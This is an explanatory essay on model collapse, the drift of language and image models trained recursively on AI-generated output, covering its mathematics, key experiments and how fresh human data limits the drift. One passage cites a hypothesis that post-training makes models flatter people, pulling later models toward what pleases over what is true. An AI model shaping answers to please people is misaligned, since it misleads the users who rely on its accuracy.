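# Can AI trained on AI output make human insight indistinguishable from imitation?

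## What is the worry about AI trained on AI output?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text comes next. Developers trained early models almost entirely on human writing. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also increasingly used synthetic data, material that a model produced. Researchers use the term recursive training when a model learns from the output of earlier models and its own output then helps to train a successor. Each round is called a generation.

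The worry is that each generation of AI models moves a little further from what people wrote and thought, like a photocopy of a photocopy, until nobody can tell which ideas came from people and which are copies. This worry contains several predictions, and evidence for one may not support the others.

### What a model learns from text

Before training, developers split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, gives the example of a model that learns from billions of sentences how often the word "president" appears with "Obama", "Trump" or "Hair Club for Men". To generate text, the model picks one token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

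Training changes the numbers inside the model until the text in front of it becomes less surprising. The usual measure of surprise is the loss, or log-perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Perplexity itself is $e^L$, and a perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as unsure as someone choosing evenly among 34 tokens.

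If a source produces text with probabilities $p$ and a model assigns that text probabilities $q$, the model's expected loss is $H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$. The term $H$ is the unpredictability of the source, which no model can reduce. The term $D$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the source's, and it is zero only when the two agree. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities towards those of whatever produced the text. If people produced it, the target is the human distribution, meaning the frequencies with which people writing without AI produce different texts, ideas and judgements. The same formula applies if an earlier model produced the text, but the target is then that model, including its mistakes. The tail of the human distribution, its unusual facts, styles and opinions, is most at risk because a limited sample may contain none of them.

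In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model only learns to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes out of this stage. Much of that harnessing is post-training, in which developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check. In *It's All Training* (2026), a study from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, researchers pretrained one model on Wikipedia and another on educational documents. Neither gave valid answers to multiple-choice questions until the researchers trained it further on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 test questions. Through post-training, developers deliberately move a chatbot's writing away from the distribution of human text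 on the web, before any later model learns from it.

### How model output becomes training data

Developers deliberately put much of the AI output in training data there. In distillation, they train one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. They also have models rewrite web pages into clearer or more instructive text, and have models attempt a problem several times and keep the solutions that pass a check. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects the output before training, such as a proof checker, a program's tests, a person or another model.

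*It's All Training* takes this approach to its limit. The researchers started with about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. They had one model write questions about each passage and a second write answers with the reasoning spelled out. This produced almost 80 billion tokens, enough to train a family of small models without any ordinary web text. One motive for such work is that new training text may run out. Communications of the ACM reports a forecast by the research institute Epoch AI that this will happen between 2026 and 2032.

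Other AI output gets into training data by accident. People post what chatbots write, and companies collect those pages along with the rest of the web. Scientific American's *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models* mentions CNET and Gizmodo among the sites that carried such text early on. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found pictures from several older image generators in LAION-5B, the collection used to train the image model Stable Diffusion. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines the case where different developers' models learn from one another through shared web data, without anyone intending it. People's choices about what to post offer some protection. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, told Communications of the ACM that people weed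 out a good deal of false or senseless material before posting.

People also put model output into data that looks entirely human. Developers pay annotators to label examples and judge answers, and Alemohammad and colleagues cite evidence that AI now produces some of those annotations. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) points to studies that find language models' influence in academic writing. Le (2026) writes in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* that the people who write new text for future models increasingly ask a model instead of finding things out for themselves. This route is probably the hardest to block, because a filter against machine-written pages will let through an article that a person typed in full from a chatbot's idea, and a record that names the person as its author will be correct.

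The danger Gal describes requires many steps, each of which depends on the output of the step before. Using synthetic data once does not create such a loop. Gal gives the example of developers who add synthetic scans to scarce real ones, once, to train a network that detects cancer in medical images.

### The hall of mirrors

Commentators often compare the outcome to a hall of mirrors, where reflections multiply without anything new coming in and a visitor soon loses sight of the original object. Blaxell's *ChatGPT* (February 2023) used the image to describe an internet that reflects existing ideas back at itself and never gets past them. A few months later, a reader used it in the comments under Slashdot's *The People Paid To Train AI Are Outsourcing Their Work To AI*. The data specialist Ravi Kiran Pagidi, quoted in Techopedia's *Model Collapse*, worries instead that future models "cannot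 tell original human signal from machine-generated recycling". Establishing Blaxell's concern about stale ideas would take different evidence from establishing Pagidi's about lost origins.

The scientific version of the worry dates from the same year, when Ilia Shumailov, Ross Anderson and their co-authors wrote *The Curse of Recursion*. They explained the paper on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge blog about computer security. A music model trained on Mozart, they suggested, would produce something like Mozart without the sparkle, which they called Salieri. They asked what the fifth or sixth model would sound like if each one were trained on the output of the one before. They acknowledged that the writer Ted Chiang had made the point first, in an essay that compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web.

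The paper later appeared in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training set. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tail of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variety. Alemohammad and colleagues called the loop "self-consuming" and named its symptoms Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. Their main conclusion was that models decline when a generation receives too little fresh real data, a condition that popular accounts tended to omit. Gal, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, has since said that collapse is an important consideration but not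 the imminent disaster described in some news coverage.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as model collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers by hand and counted eight definitions. Three concern a model's error on real data, and define collapse as a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. Four concern the model's output: its variety shrinks towards nothing, whole categories vanish or blur together, the tail of the distribution disappears, or the model begins to produce things that the real data never contained. The last applies when the usual relation between the amount of data and performance changes. Researchers using different definitions can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.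 They counted this as collapse, but another group concluded from the same curve that collapse had been avoided, because it reserved the word for error that keeps growing.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses the related term "knowledge collapse" for a continuous narrowing of ideas that would spread beyond the models into society.

### Drift, refinement, imitation and insight

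"Collapse" covers so much that a plainer word, "drift", is useful. Models drift when they move away from the human distribution without doing better on any test independent of them. Similarly, a bread recipe has drifted if cooks copy it from one another a little carelessly, an odd step about resting the dough overnight drops out, and nobody in a blind tasting finds the bread any better.

Now suppose each cook bakes the bread and keeps only the changes that blind tasters prefer. The recipe still moves away from the original, but this is refinement, because the changes improve it on an independent test. The improvement may come with a loss elsewhere. For example, a round of training can improve a model's arithmetic but make it lose a regional dialect, which an arithmetic test will not reveal.

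An insight is an idea that the source material did not already contain and that holds up when tested. For example, a cook might suspect that an ingredient no cookbook mentions will keep bread fresh for a week, bake loaves with and without it, and turn out to be right. An imitation reproduces or recombines the patterns of its source material without adding such an idea, as when a cook merges two printed recipes into a third with a predictable result. Neither definition depends on who did the thinking. People imitate much of the time, and whether a model's output contains an insight has to be determined case by case.

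A difference between a model's output and human writing does not by itself show harm. Human text contains wrong sums and popular misconceptions, and a model that matched it perfectly would repeat them at the same rate. A model that always added correctly would differ from human text because it had improved.

*It's All Training* reports a case in which training text very unlike ordinary human prose went together with a clear gain. Its synthetic corpus contains reasoning in a shorthand of arrows and certainty marks. When the researchers removed this reasoning and retrained one of their models, its accuracy on open-ended tasks fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. With the reasoning in place, the model beat two otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia and educational documents by 11 to 17 percentage points, even after those two had received their post-training. The facts came from human-written articles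 and a stronger existing model supplied examples of the reasoning, so the result does not show that models can do without people. The models trained on the synthetic corpus also did markedly worse than a comparable open model on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

Closeness is no guarantee of health either. Le points out that when the world changes, even a perfect copy goes out of date.

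### Three claims

The worry consists of three claims. The first is that recursive training makes models drift. Researchers can test this directly by measuring a model's loss on unseen human text, how much of the tail of the distribution survives, and whether the model improved in other ways. The consultant Saachin Bhatt told Techopedia that there is no credible public evidence of such damage in the GPT, Gemini, Claude or Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions assume developers discard all earlier data at every generation, which they consider unrealistic, though they do take the threat to the tail seriously.

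A further claim is that nobody can tell whether models are drifting or improving. This becomes plausible when the judges are models, or people who reward whatever reads well. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) describes how such drift might happen: post-training shapes answers to please people, those answers enter later training sets, and models move towards what people like at the expense of what is true. The claim fails wherever somebody can apply a test that doesn't depend on those judges, such as a measurement or a formal proof. It is much less obvious what that test would be for an essay or a piece of advice.

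Another claim is that nobody can identify the human original any longer. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* presents this as a forecast that "the line between authentic human knowledge and algorithmic pastiche may dissolve". Much depends on provenance, a record of where a text or idea came from rather than a guess based on its content. If libraries hold dated copies of what people wrote before 2022, those originals remain identifiable however badly later models drift.

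The claims can conflict, because less drift can make human writing harder to pick out. Human writing would stand out beside the output of a model that had drifted into gibberish. But if a model had not drifted at all and matched the human distribution exactly, no reader could tell its text from a person's, and only provenance could separate the two.

The source of a text is also easier to identify than the source of an idea. Suppose a chemist asks a chatbot for suggestions, tries one in the laboratory, finds that it works and writes up the result unaided. The test and the text are the chemist's, but the suggestion came from the model, which may have composed it from patterns in thousands of papers or taken it nearly whole from a forum post that another chemist wrote years ago.

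## Why would a model trained on model output drift?

In the simplest version of the loop, the first model trains on human writing and each later model trains only on the output of the one before it. Developers do not train models this way, and continuing to include human data changes the outcome considerably. But the closed loop makes it possible to separate the causes of drift, some of which would operate even if every model learned its training data perfectly.

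Shumailov and colleagues describe a training set as a mixture of the newest model's output, the previous model's training data, and the original human data. Their proofs cover only the closed loop, where the training set consists entirely of the newest model's output. *Nature* first printed this condition with a wrong symbol, which *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed.

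### Rare items disappear by chance

Suppose a model has learned the frequencies of words exactly, and one word has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The model now writes 1,000 words. The chance that this word is nowhere among them is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

If a word is missing from one model's output, the next model, which learns frequencies by counting, gives it a probability of zero. That model never writes the word, so no later model can learn it.

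The word may also turn up two or three times, and on average these gains exactly balance the losses. If a model gives a word probability $p$, the word appears $np$ times on average in a sample of $n$ words, so the next model's probability for it is also $p$ on average. The word's average frequency over many separate runs of the loop therefore stays the same. But after 100 generations, only about 2% of runs still contain the word. It appears about 50 times per 1,000 words in those runs, which keeps the average across all runs at one per 1,000.

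Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long a word lasts. If it occurs $\lambda$ times in the original data, its chance of surviving $k$ generations is at least

$$1-e^{-\lambda g_k},\qquad \tfrac1k\le g_k\le\tfrac3k,$$

and for rare words this bound is close to the true value. In a large corpus, the formula gives these chances of survival:

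| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% | 18% |

A word that occurs ten times as often lasts about ten times as long. The size of the corpus does not matter as long as each generation writes as much as the last, so a word that occurs once in a corpus of a trillion words is as fragile as one that occurs once in a corpus of a thousand. Suresh and colleagues also ran the loop on Wikipedia text with simple models that predict a word from the few words before it, generating a million tokens each time. Their proof does not cover models that use longer stretches of text, but their formula predicted the number of surviving items well for those models too.

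Variety as a whole declines much more slowly. One way to measure it is the chance $D$ that two words drawn at random from a model differ. Drawing two words from the next model amounts to picking two entries from the sample of $n$ words on which it trained. With probability $1/n$ both picks land on the same entry, and the words are bound to match. Otherwise they land on two entries that the previous model drew independently, and these differ with probability $D$. On average, then,

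$$D_{k+1}=\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)D_k .$$

At $n=1{,}000$, $D$ halves in about 693 generations. Biologists use the same calculation, the Wright–Fisher model, to describe how gene variants disappear from a population of fixed size when no variant has an advantage.

The loop stops changing once only one word is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that each word's chance of being the one left equals its share of the original distribution, so the loop gradually replaces the whole distribution with one random draw from it.

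How long does this take? Schaeffer and colleagues give the expected time as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{generations until total collapse}]\;\propto\; n\,H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of how varied it is. "Total collapse" here means that only one outcome remains. For two possible outcomes and a large sample the formula is right, with a constant of 2. For many outcomes it overstates the time. Every entry in a sample is a copy of some entry in the sample before, and if one traces these lines of descent backwards they merge, on average into a single ancestor after about $2n$ generations. Total collapse therefore takes about $2n$ generations at most on average, however varied the original was.

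The correction hardly affects Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion. They estimate that there are around a quadrillion tokens of public text, so developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. That much text does little to protect the tail, however, because items that occur only once or twice disappear within a few generations at any sample size.

### A bell curve shrinks and wanders

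Words are either present or absent. For quantities that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel, the standard toy model is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Each generation draws $n$ numbers from the current curve. The next model calculates their mean and variance and uses these as its own:

$$\mu_{k+1}=\mu_k+\frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt n}\,z_k,\qquad \sigma^2_{k+1}=\sigma^2_k\,\frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}.$$

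Here $z_k$ is a random number from a standard bell curve, and $\chi^2_{n-1}/(n-1)$ is a random factor that averages exactly 1.

The variance tends to shrink even though the factor averages 1, because the errors multiply. If one generation overestimates the variance by half and the next underestimates it by half, the variance ends up at $1.5\times0.5=0.75$ of the original. In a typical run the variance is multiplied by about $e^{-1/n}$ each generation, so with 1,000 samples it halves in roughly 690 generations, about the same pace as variety in the word model. Suresh and colleagues prove that the spread goes to zero with probability 1, and that the time this takes grows in proportion to $n$.

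The mean drifts for a different reason. Each generation estimates it with a random error of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the next generation starts from that estimate. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) isolates this effect by holding the standard deviation fixed at 1. After $T$ generations, the variance of the estimated mean is $T/n$. With 1,000 samples per generation, the mean has typically moved by one standard deviation after 1,000 generations. The output is still as varied as the original data, but it is centred on the wrong value.

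When both effects operate, the mean takes smaller steps as the spread shrinks, and eventually stops moving. Suresh and colleagues plotted 25 runs with 100 samples per generation. The spread went to zero in every run, and the means settled at different values.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance vanishes and that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the growing distance to the wandering mean, not the vanishing tail. An average over runs can be very unlike a typical run. In a version where the mean is known, Xu and colleagues show that the expected squared error of the variance grows as $(1+2/n)^T-1$, while the probability that the variance is close to zero approaches 1. The expected error grows because the variance explodes in a few runs, which dominate the average.

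More data slows both effects. Xu and colleagues calculate that if each generation draws twice as many samples as the last, the error of the mean never exceeds $2/n$, twice the error of a model trained once on $n$ real samples. To keep the error bounded, the sample has to grow faster than linearly with the number of generations, and faster still if the estimation method is biased, which takes more computing power each time.

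### Errors that more data does not cure

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish chance errors like these from two kinds that would remain even with unlimited data. The first occurs when a model can't represent the true distribution. If the data form two humps and the model can only produce one, it will fit a single hump over both, and every later generation will inherit the error. The second can occur even when the model could represent the true distribution, because the training method or its objective favours some other solution.

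Training errors of this second sort can accumulate over generations. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies the type of model behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and it generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. When the errors are small, the model's divergence from the real data behaves like a weighted sum of the training errors of all earlier generations. An error made $m$ generations ago has weight $(1-\alpha)^{2m}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of fresh real data in each round. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the weights approach 1 and old errors stop fading. In a simulation with 10% fresh data, the output spread out over 20 generations instead of narrowing, so drift does not always reduce variety.

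Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan also found, in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), that drift can occur without any learning error. They examine truncation, the common practice of stopping the clean-up slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable. Truncation leaves a little noise in the output of even a perfectly trained model. The next model learns this slightly blurred distribution faithfully and adds its own blur.

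Khelifa and colleagues could work out exactly where this loop ends. Suppose each generation stops a short time $t_0$ before the clean-up would be complete, and let $B_j$ be the real data after $j$ rounds of the blur that this leaves. The distribution then approaches

$$p_\infty=w_1B_1+w_2B_2+w_3B_3+\cdots,\qquad w_j=\alpha(1-\alpha)^{j-1},$$

a mixture of the real data blurred once, twice, three times and so on, in which the more blurred versions have less weight. Blurring removes fine detail first. Take data with two humps, centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $t_0=0.01$, material that has been through more than about 155 rounds has only one hump left. As the share of fresh data falls towards zero, the limit approaches the pure noise from which the model starts generating, whatever the original data looked like.

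Truncation is at least easy to correct. If developers stop sampling a little later in each generation, so that $t_0$ shrinks towards zero, the accumulated blur disappears in the long run. Many modern samplers already apply some correction at the end, although Khelifa and colleagues consider early stopping standard.

Sampling that favours likely outputs is a stronger and more familiar cause of drift. Developers often sample this way because a model's most probable outputs tend to look better. In the Gaussian model, Alemohammad and colleagues represent this preference by multiplying the variance by a number $\lambda$ below 1 before drawing the sample. With $\lambda=0.7$, the variance halves in about two generations. Chance errors take roughly 690 generations to halve it at a sample size of 1,000, and a larger sample does not offset the effect of $\lambda$.

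The equivalent for text is a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares its probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose people choose between two phrasings 60% and 40% of the time. A model that has learned this perfectly will write the more common phrasing 69% of the time at this setting. If each later model learns its predecessor's output perfectly and uses the same setting, the figure rises to 84% in the second generation and 96% in the third.

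### What the loop converges to

Cognitive scientists studied such chains long before they became a concern with chatbots. People learn a language from speakers who learned it from others, which researchers call iterated learning. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) asked what a language would look like after many such steps.

In their model, each learner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities $P(h)$ for the possible languages $h$ before hearing anything. The learner hears some utterances $d$ and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

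$$P(h\mid d)\propto P(d\mid h)\,P(h).$$

The learner then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities and produces utterances for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish prove that after enough generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, regardless of which language the first speaker used.

The proof begins with a generation that speaks each language as often as the prior predicts. Its utterances then occur as often as a learner with that prior would expect. Averaging the next learners' updated probabilities over utterances with those frequencies gives back the prior, so the next generation has the same mixture of languages. Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there, and if it can get from any language to any other, it reaches the prior from every starting point.

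In a small example of this pull, learners choose between two languages, A and B, and think A is four times as likely as B before they hear anything. Each learner hears one utterance from the previous speaker, which indicates that speaker's language correctly 90% of the time. If the first speaker uses B, the next learner ends up with A 37% of the time. By the fifth learner the figure is 77%, and it levels off at 80%, their prior probability for A. More utterances per learner would slow the change, but the figure would still level off at 80%.

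The result assumes that all learners share the same prior and way of learning, that each hears only the previous learner, and that the chain can eventually leave any language. It also assumes that learners pick a language at random according to the updated probabilities. If they always choose the most probable language instead, the outcome depends on both the prior and the amount of evidence. In the example, such learners would choose whichever language the one utterance they heard favored, and the chain would spend half its time in each language despite the mild preference for A. If their prior for A were 95% instead of 80%, no single utterance could make B more probable than A, and B would vanish in one generation.

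The word-counting model from earlier breaks one of these assumptions. A model that learns by counting has no prior expectations, so a lost word never returns and the chain gets trapped with the words that remain. The human data still determine which words can survive and how likely each is to do so. Bayesian learners can bring back a word missing from their data, but only because their prior expectations allow for it, and in the long run their output reflects only those expectations.

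If this carried over to AI, the assumptions that survive would be those built into the models through the design of the network, the training method, and the choices of the people who set them up. The human text would determine only where the loop began. But developers often start each generation from a model already pretrained on human text and only adjust it with newer data. The assumptions already in that model come largely from people, so the output of such a loop might move back towards older human writing.

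The analogy is loose in other ways too. Neural networks are not exact Bayesian learners, and developers rarely use the same model twice. Convergence towards a learner's preferences is also not always damaging. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) reports that generations of simplified neural networks, trained on one another's output, can settle on data with a stable, orderly structure. The researchers contrast this with model collapse in the sense of falling performance, but say their theory still has to be extended to more realistic networks.

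### The founding experiments

The best-known experiments used models that are small by today's standards, and their value is now mainly historical. Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125M, a Meta language model with 125 million adjustable numbers, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They ran each experiment five times.

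In one version, later generations saw none of the original training text. The models still learned part of the task but became worse at predicting real articles. The paper describes the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues read the published curves as an early rise followed by a partial recovery, with perplexity levelling off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. In another version, a random tenth of the original text stayed in the training data, and the damage was minor.

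Over successive generations, more of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned a high probability, as one would expect if the tail were vanishing. Later generations also began to produce sequences that the first model would almost never have generated. For example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant passage about revival architecture. By the fifth generation the continuation was a list of languages, and by the ninth it was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

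To test whether this kind of repetition was the cause, the researchers penalised models for repeating themselves. The models then chose less suitable words, and their successors' perplexity was double that of the original.

It is unclear how much of this decline was due to chance errors. Shumailov and colleagues generated the text by beam search, which follows several continuations at once, here five, and keeps the most probable. This favours likely text in every generation, much like a low temperature. That bias and the limits of a small model probably explain most of the decline, since chance errors would take far longer to ruin common text. The loop was also not completely closed, because every continuation began from a block of human writing.

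Alemohammad and colleagues ran the cleaner test, because they trained their image models from scratch in every generation. They trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces, and then trained each successor on 70,000 faces that its predecessor had generated. They measured quality by precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and variety by recall, the share of real images that the model's output comes close to.

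When sampling did not favor likely images, both measures fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern appeared on the faces and grew stronger with each generation. The researchers suggest that it may be a fingerprint of the network's design. If so, it is a visible example of what iterated learning predicts, since a quirk of the network that was never in the photographs gradually came to dominate the pictures.

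When the researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.7, the faces kept their quality but variety fell even faster. They saw the same trade-off in a diffusion model trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. With neutral sampling, the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. With sampling that favoured likely images, they stayed readable, but the model ended up drawing nearly the same ten digits over and over, which a person looking at one digit at a time would not have noticed.

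### Some human writing drifts more than other writing

These experiments each started from only one or two collections of data, so they do not show how much the results depended on that choice. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, compared five collections: two of Twitter posts, two of Reddit posts and one of Wikipedia paragraphs. Their loop was milder than a closed one because they added new human texts in every generation. In each generation, they picked one of four small language models at random, trained it on 4,000 texts from a growing pool, and added some of its output to the pool.

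On one of the Twitter collections, quality and variety hardly changed over 20 generations when a sixteenth of the new material was synthetic. The losses grew as that share rose to a half, but levelled off beyond that. One Reddit collection also lost a good deal of quality and variety, while the other lost little. The Wikipedia results were strange, with the largest drops at intermediate shares of synthetic data.

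Kovač and colleagues divided four of the collections into 800 clusters of similar texts, ran two loops on each cluster, 1,600 in all, and looked for features of the human data that predicted the losses. Variety of wording was the most consistent predictor and was associated with larger losses. High-quality human text was associated with smaller losses. Variety of meaning was also associated with smaller losses of quality, but across all the data it had no clear relation to the loss of variety.

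Varied wording makes matters worse, and word frequency may explain why. The more different words a collection of a given size contains, the fewer times each one occurs on average, and the sooner it is likely to disappear. The study does not test this explanation. It also relies on correlations, and it used a language model, Llama 3.3, to score the quality of the texts, so the scores partly reflect that model's biases.

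Kovač and colleagues then trained models on several sources together. The text a model generated for one source depended mostly on the human data from that source, so Reddit-style text could deteriorate while Wikipedia-style text kept its quality. Repeated training on model output strengthened, weakened or reversed political slant, depending on the leaning of the initial human posts.

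## Does the drift continue when human data stays in the mix?

The closed loop discards every human text after the first model. On the web, however, old pages stay online, people keep writing new ones, and model output accumulates beside both. Whether models still drift depends largely on what data each generation keeps and how much new human data arrives.

### Replacing, accumulating and sampling

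Researchers compare three ways to train a series of models. Under replacement, each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Under accumulation, each model's output is added to a pool that still contains the human data, and the next model trains on the whole pool. Under a fixed budget, the pool also grows, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size because computing power is limited.

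In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a new model was then trained either on that collection alone (replacement) or on all the collections so far, including the original (accumulation). Under replacement, the loss on unseen stories rose for models of every size, and by the eighth generation the largest model was writing non-words such as "lovedk". Under accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so this experiment shows the value of keeping the original data even when humans didn't write it.

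An accumulating pool also gives later models more training data, which might have explained the difference. To check, the researchers repeated the replacement experiment with synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated pool. The models still deteriorated, though more slowly.

The results for other kinds of data were less uniform. A diffusion model of drug molecules, trained on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes, had a roughly constant error over eight generations of accumulation. Under replacement, most of the damage came in the first generation trained on synthetic shapes. An older type of image generator, trained on 200,000 photographs of celebrities, ended up producing essentially a single face under replacement. Accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues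 mention an earlier study in which a different image model, trained on far fewer pictures, deteriorated quickly even though its data accumulated.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, added the fixed budget to the comparison. They tested the regimes in several settings, including the Gaussian model and kernel density estimation, which builds a distribution by placing a small bump on every data point. They found that with a fixed budget, the loss on test data worsened gradually instead of exploding. Kovač and colleagues' experiments with tweets and Reddit posts also used a fixed budget, since each model trained on 4,000 texts from a growing pool.

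### Why accumulation limits the error

Suppose each generation estimates an average from batches of equal size. Let $x_n$ be the estimate after $n$ generations and $e_n$ the chance error of the $n$th batch. Under replacement, the new batch is centred on the last estimate and nothing else counts, so $x_n=x_{n-1}+e_n$ and the errors pile up. Under accumulation, the new batch makes up only $1/n$ of the pool:

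$$x_n=\frac{n-1}{n}\,x_{n-1}+\frac1n\,(x_{n-1}+e_n)=x_{n-1}+\frac{e_n}{n}.$$

The chance error of the hundredth batch therefore moves the estimate by only a hundredth of its size. Relative to the first model's expected squared error, the total is

$$1+\frac1{2^2}+\frac1{3^2}+\dots+\frac1{n^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64,$$

however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same bound for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of $d$ inputs to noisy data. With $T$ examples per generation and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the first model's expected error is $\sigma^2d/(T-d-1)$. Accumulation multiplies this by at most 1.64, while replacement multiplies it by $n$.

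The same arithmetic gives the other regimes. In this table, the first model's expected squared error is 1, and only the last column adds human data after the first generation:

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing synthetic sets | Fixed budget | Accumulation | Human data only, accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.01 |
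| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.001 |

Larger synthetic sets slow the growth of the error but never stop it. A fixed budget does better in this simple case because the pool still limits the drift, although each random selection adds some error. The last column shows what is lost when the pool grows only with model output. The models stay about as good as the first one, whereas the same amount of human data would have kept improving them.

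### How much new human data is enough?

People add new writing to the web, but no reliable labels separate it from machine text. Turgeman and Tirer (*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, 2026) worked out when unlabelled human data is enough to avoid collapse. Their model is a bell curve in any number of dimensions, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The covariance describes how widely the quantities spread and how they vary together.

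The first model fits this curve to an initial pool of $N_1$ human samples. Round $t$ adds a batch of $b_t$ new samples, bringing the pool to $N_{t+1}$ samples. Each new sample comes from a person with probability $r_t$ and from the current model otherwise. The next model fits the curve to the whole pool and weights all samples equally. The new batch makes up a fraction $w_t=b_t/N_{t+1}$ of the pool.

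Turgeman and Tirer prove that the estimate converges to the truth exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,w_t=\infty.$$

If this sum grows without limit, the expected squared error of the mean, the expected error of the covariance, and the expected squared distance between the fitted and true distributions all go to zero. If the sum is finite, none of them goes to zero.

The reason is easiest to see for the mean. Call its current error $\delta_t$. The human part of the new batch is centred on the truth and the synthetic part on the model's mistaken value, so

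$$\delta_{t+1}=(1-r_tw_t)\,\delta_t+\text{new chance error}.$$

Each round removes a fraction $r_tw_t$ of the old error. If these fractions add up to a finite total, some of the old error always remains, but if the total grows without limit, all of it eventually disappears. The new chance errors don't prevent this, since they shrink as the pool grows.

With batches of equal size, $w_t$ falls roughly as $1/t$. If people write a fixed share $r$ of each batch, the sum is $r(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots)$, which grows without limit, so the estimate converges to the truth even if $r$ is only 1%. If the human share falls as $1/\ln t$, the sum of $1/(t\ln t)$ also grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the estimate still converges. If the share falls as $1/t$, the sum of $1/t^2$ is finite, and the estimate never reaches the truth.

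Convergence in the long run can still be very slow. The next table takes an error in the mean at generation 10 and calculates how much of it is left later, if the first batch is the same size as the others:

| Human share of each batch | Converges? | Left at generation 1,000 | Left at generation 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | yes | 10% | 0.3% |
| 10% | yes | 63% | 32% |
| $1/\ln t$ | yes | 34% | 17% |
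| $1/t$ | no | 91% | 90% |

The share $1/\ln t$ does better here than a constant 10% because it stays above 10% for the first 22,000 generations.

In this criterion, the product $r_tw_t$ is the amount of new human data divided by the size of the whole pool. Suppose people write the same amount in every generation. If machine output is also constant, the pool grows steadily and the estimate converges. If machine output grows by a fixed percentage each generation, the sum of these products is finite and the estimate does not converge, even though people never stop writing.

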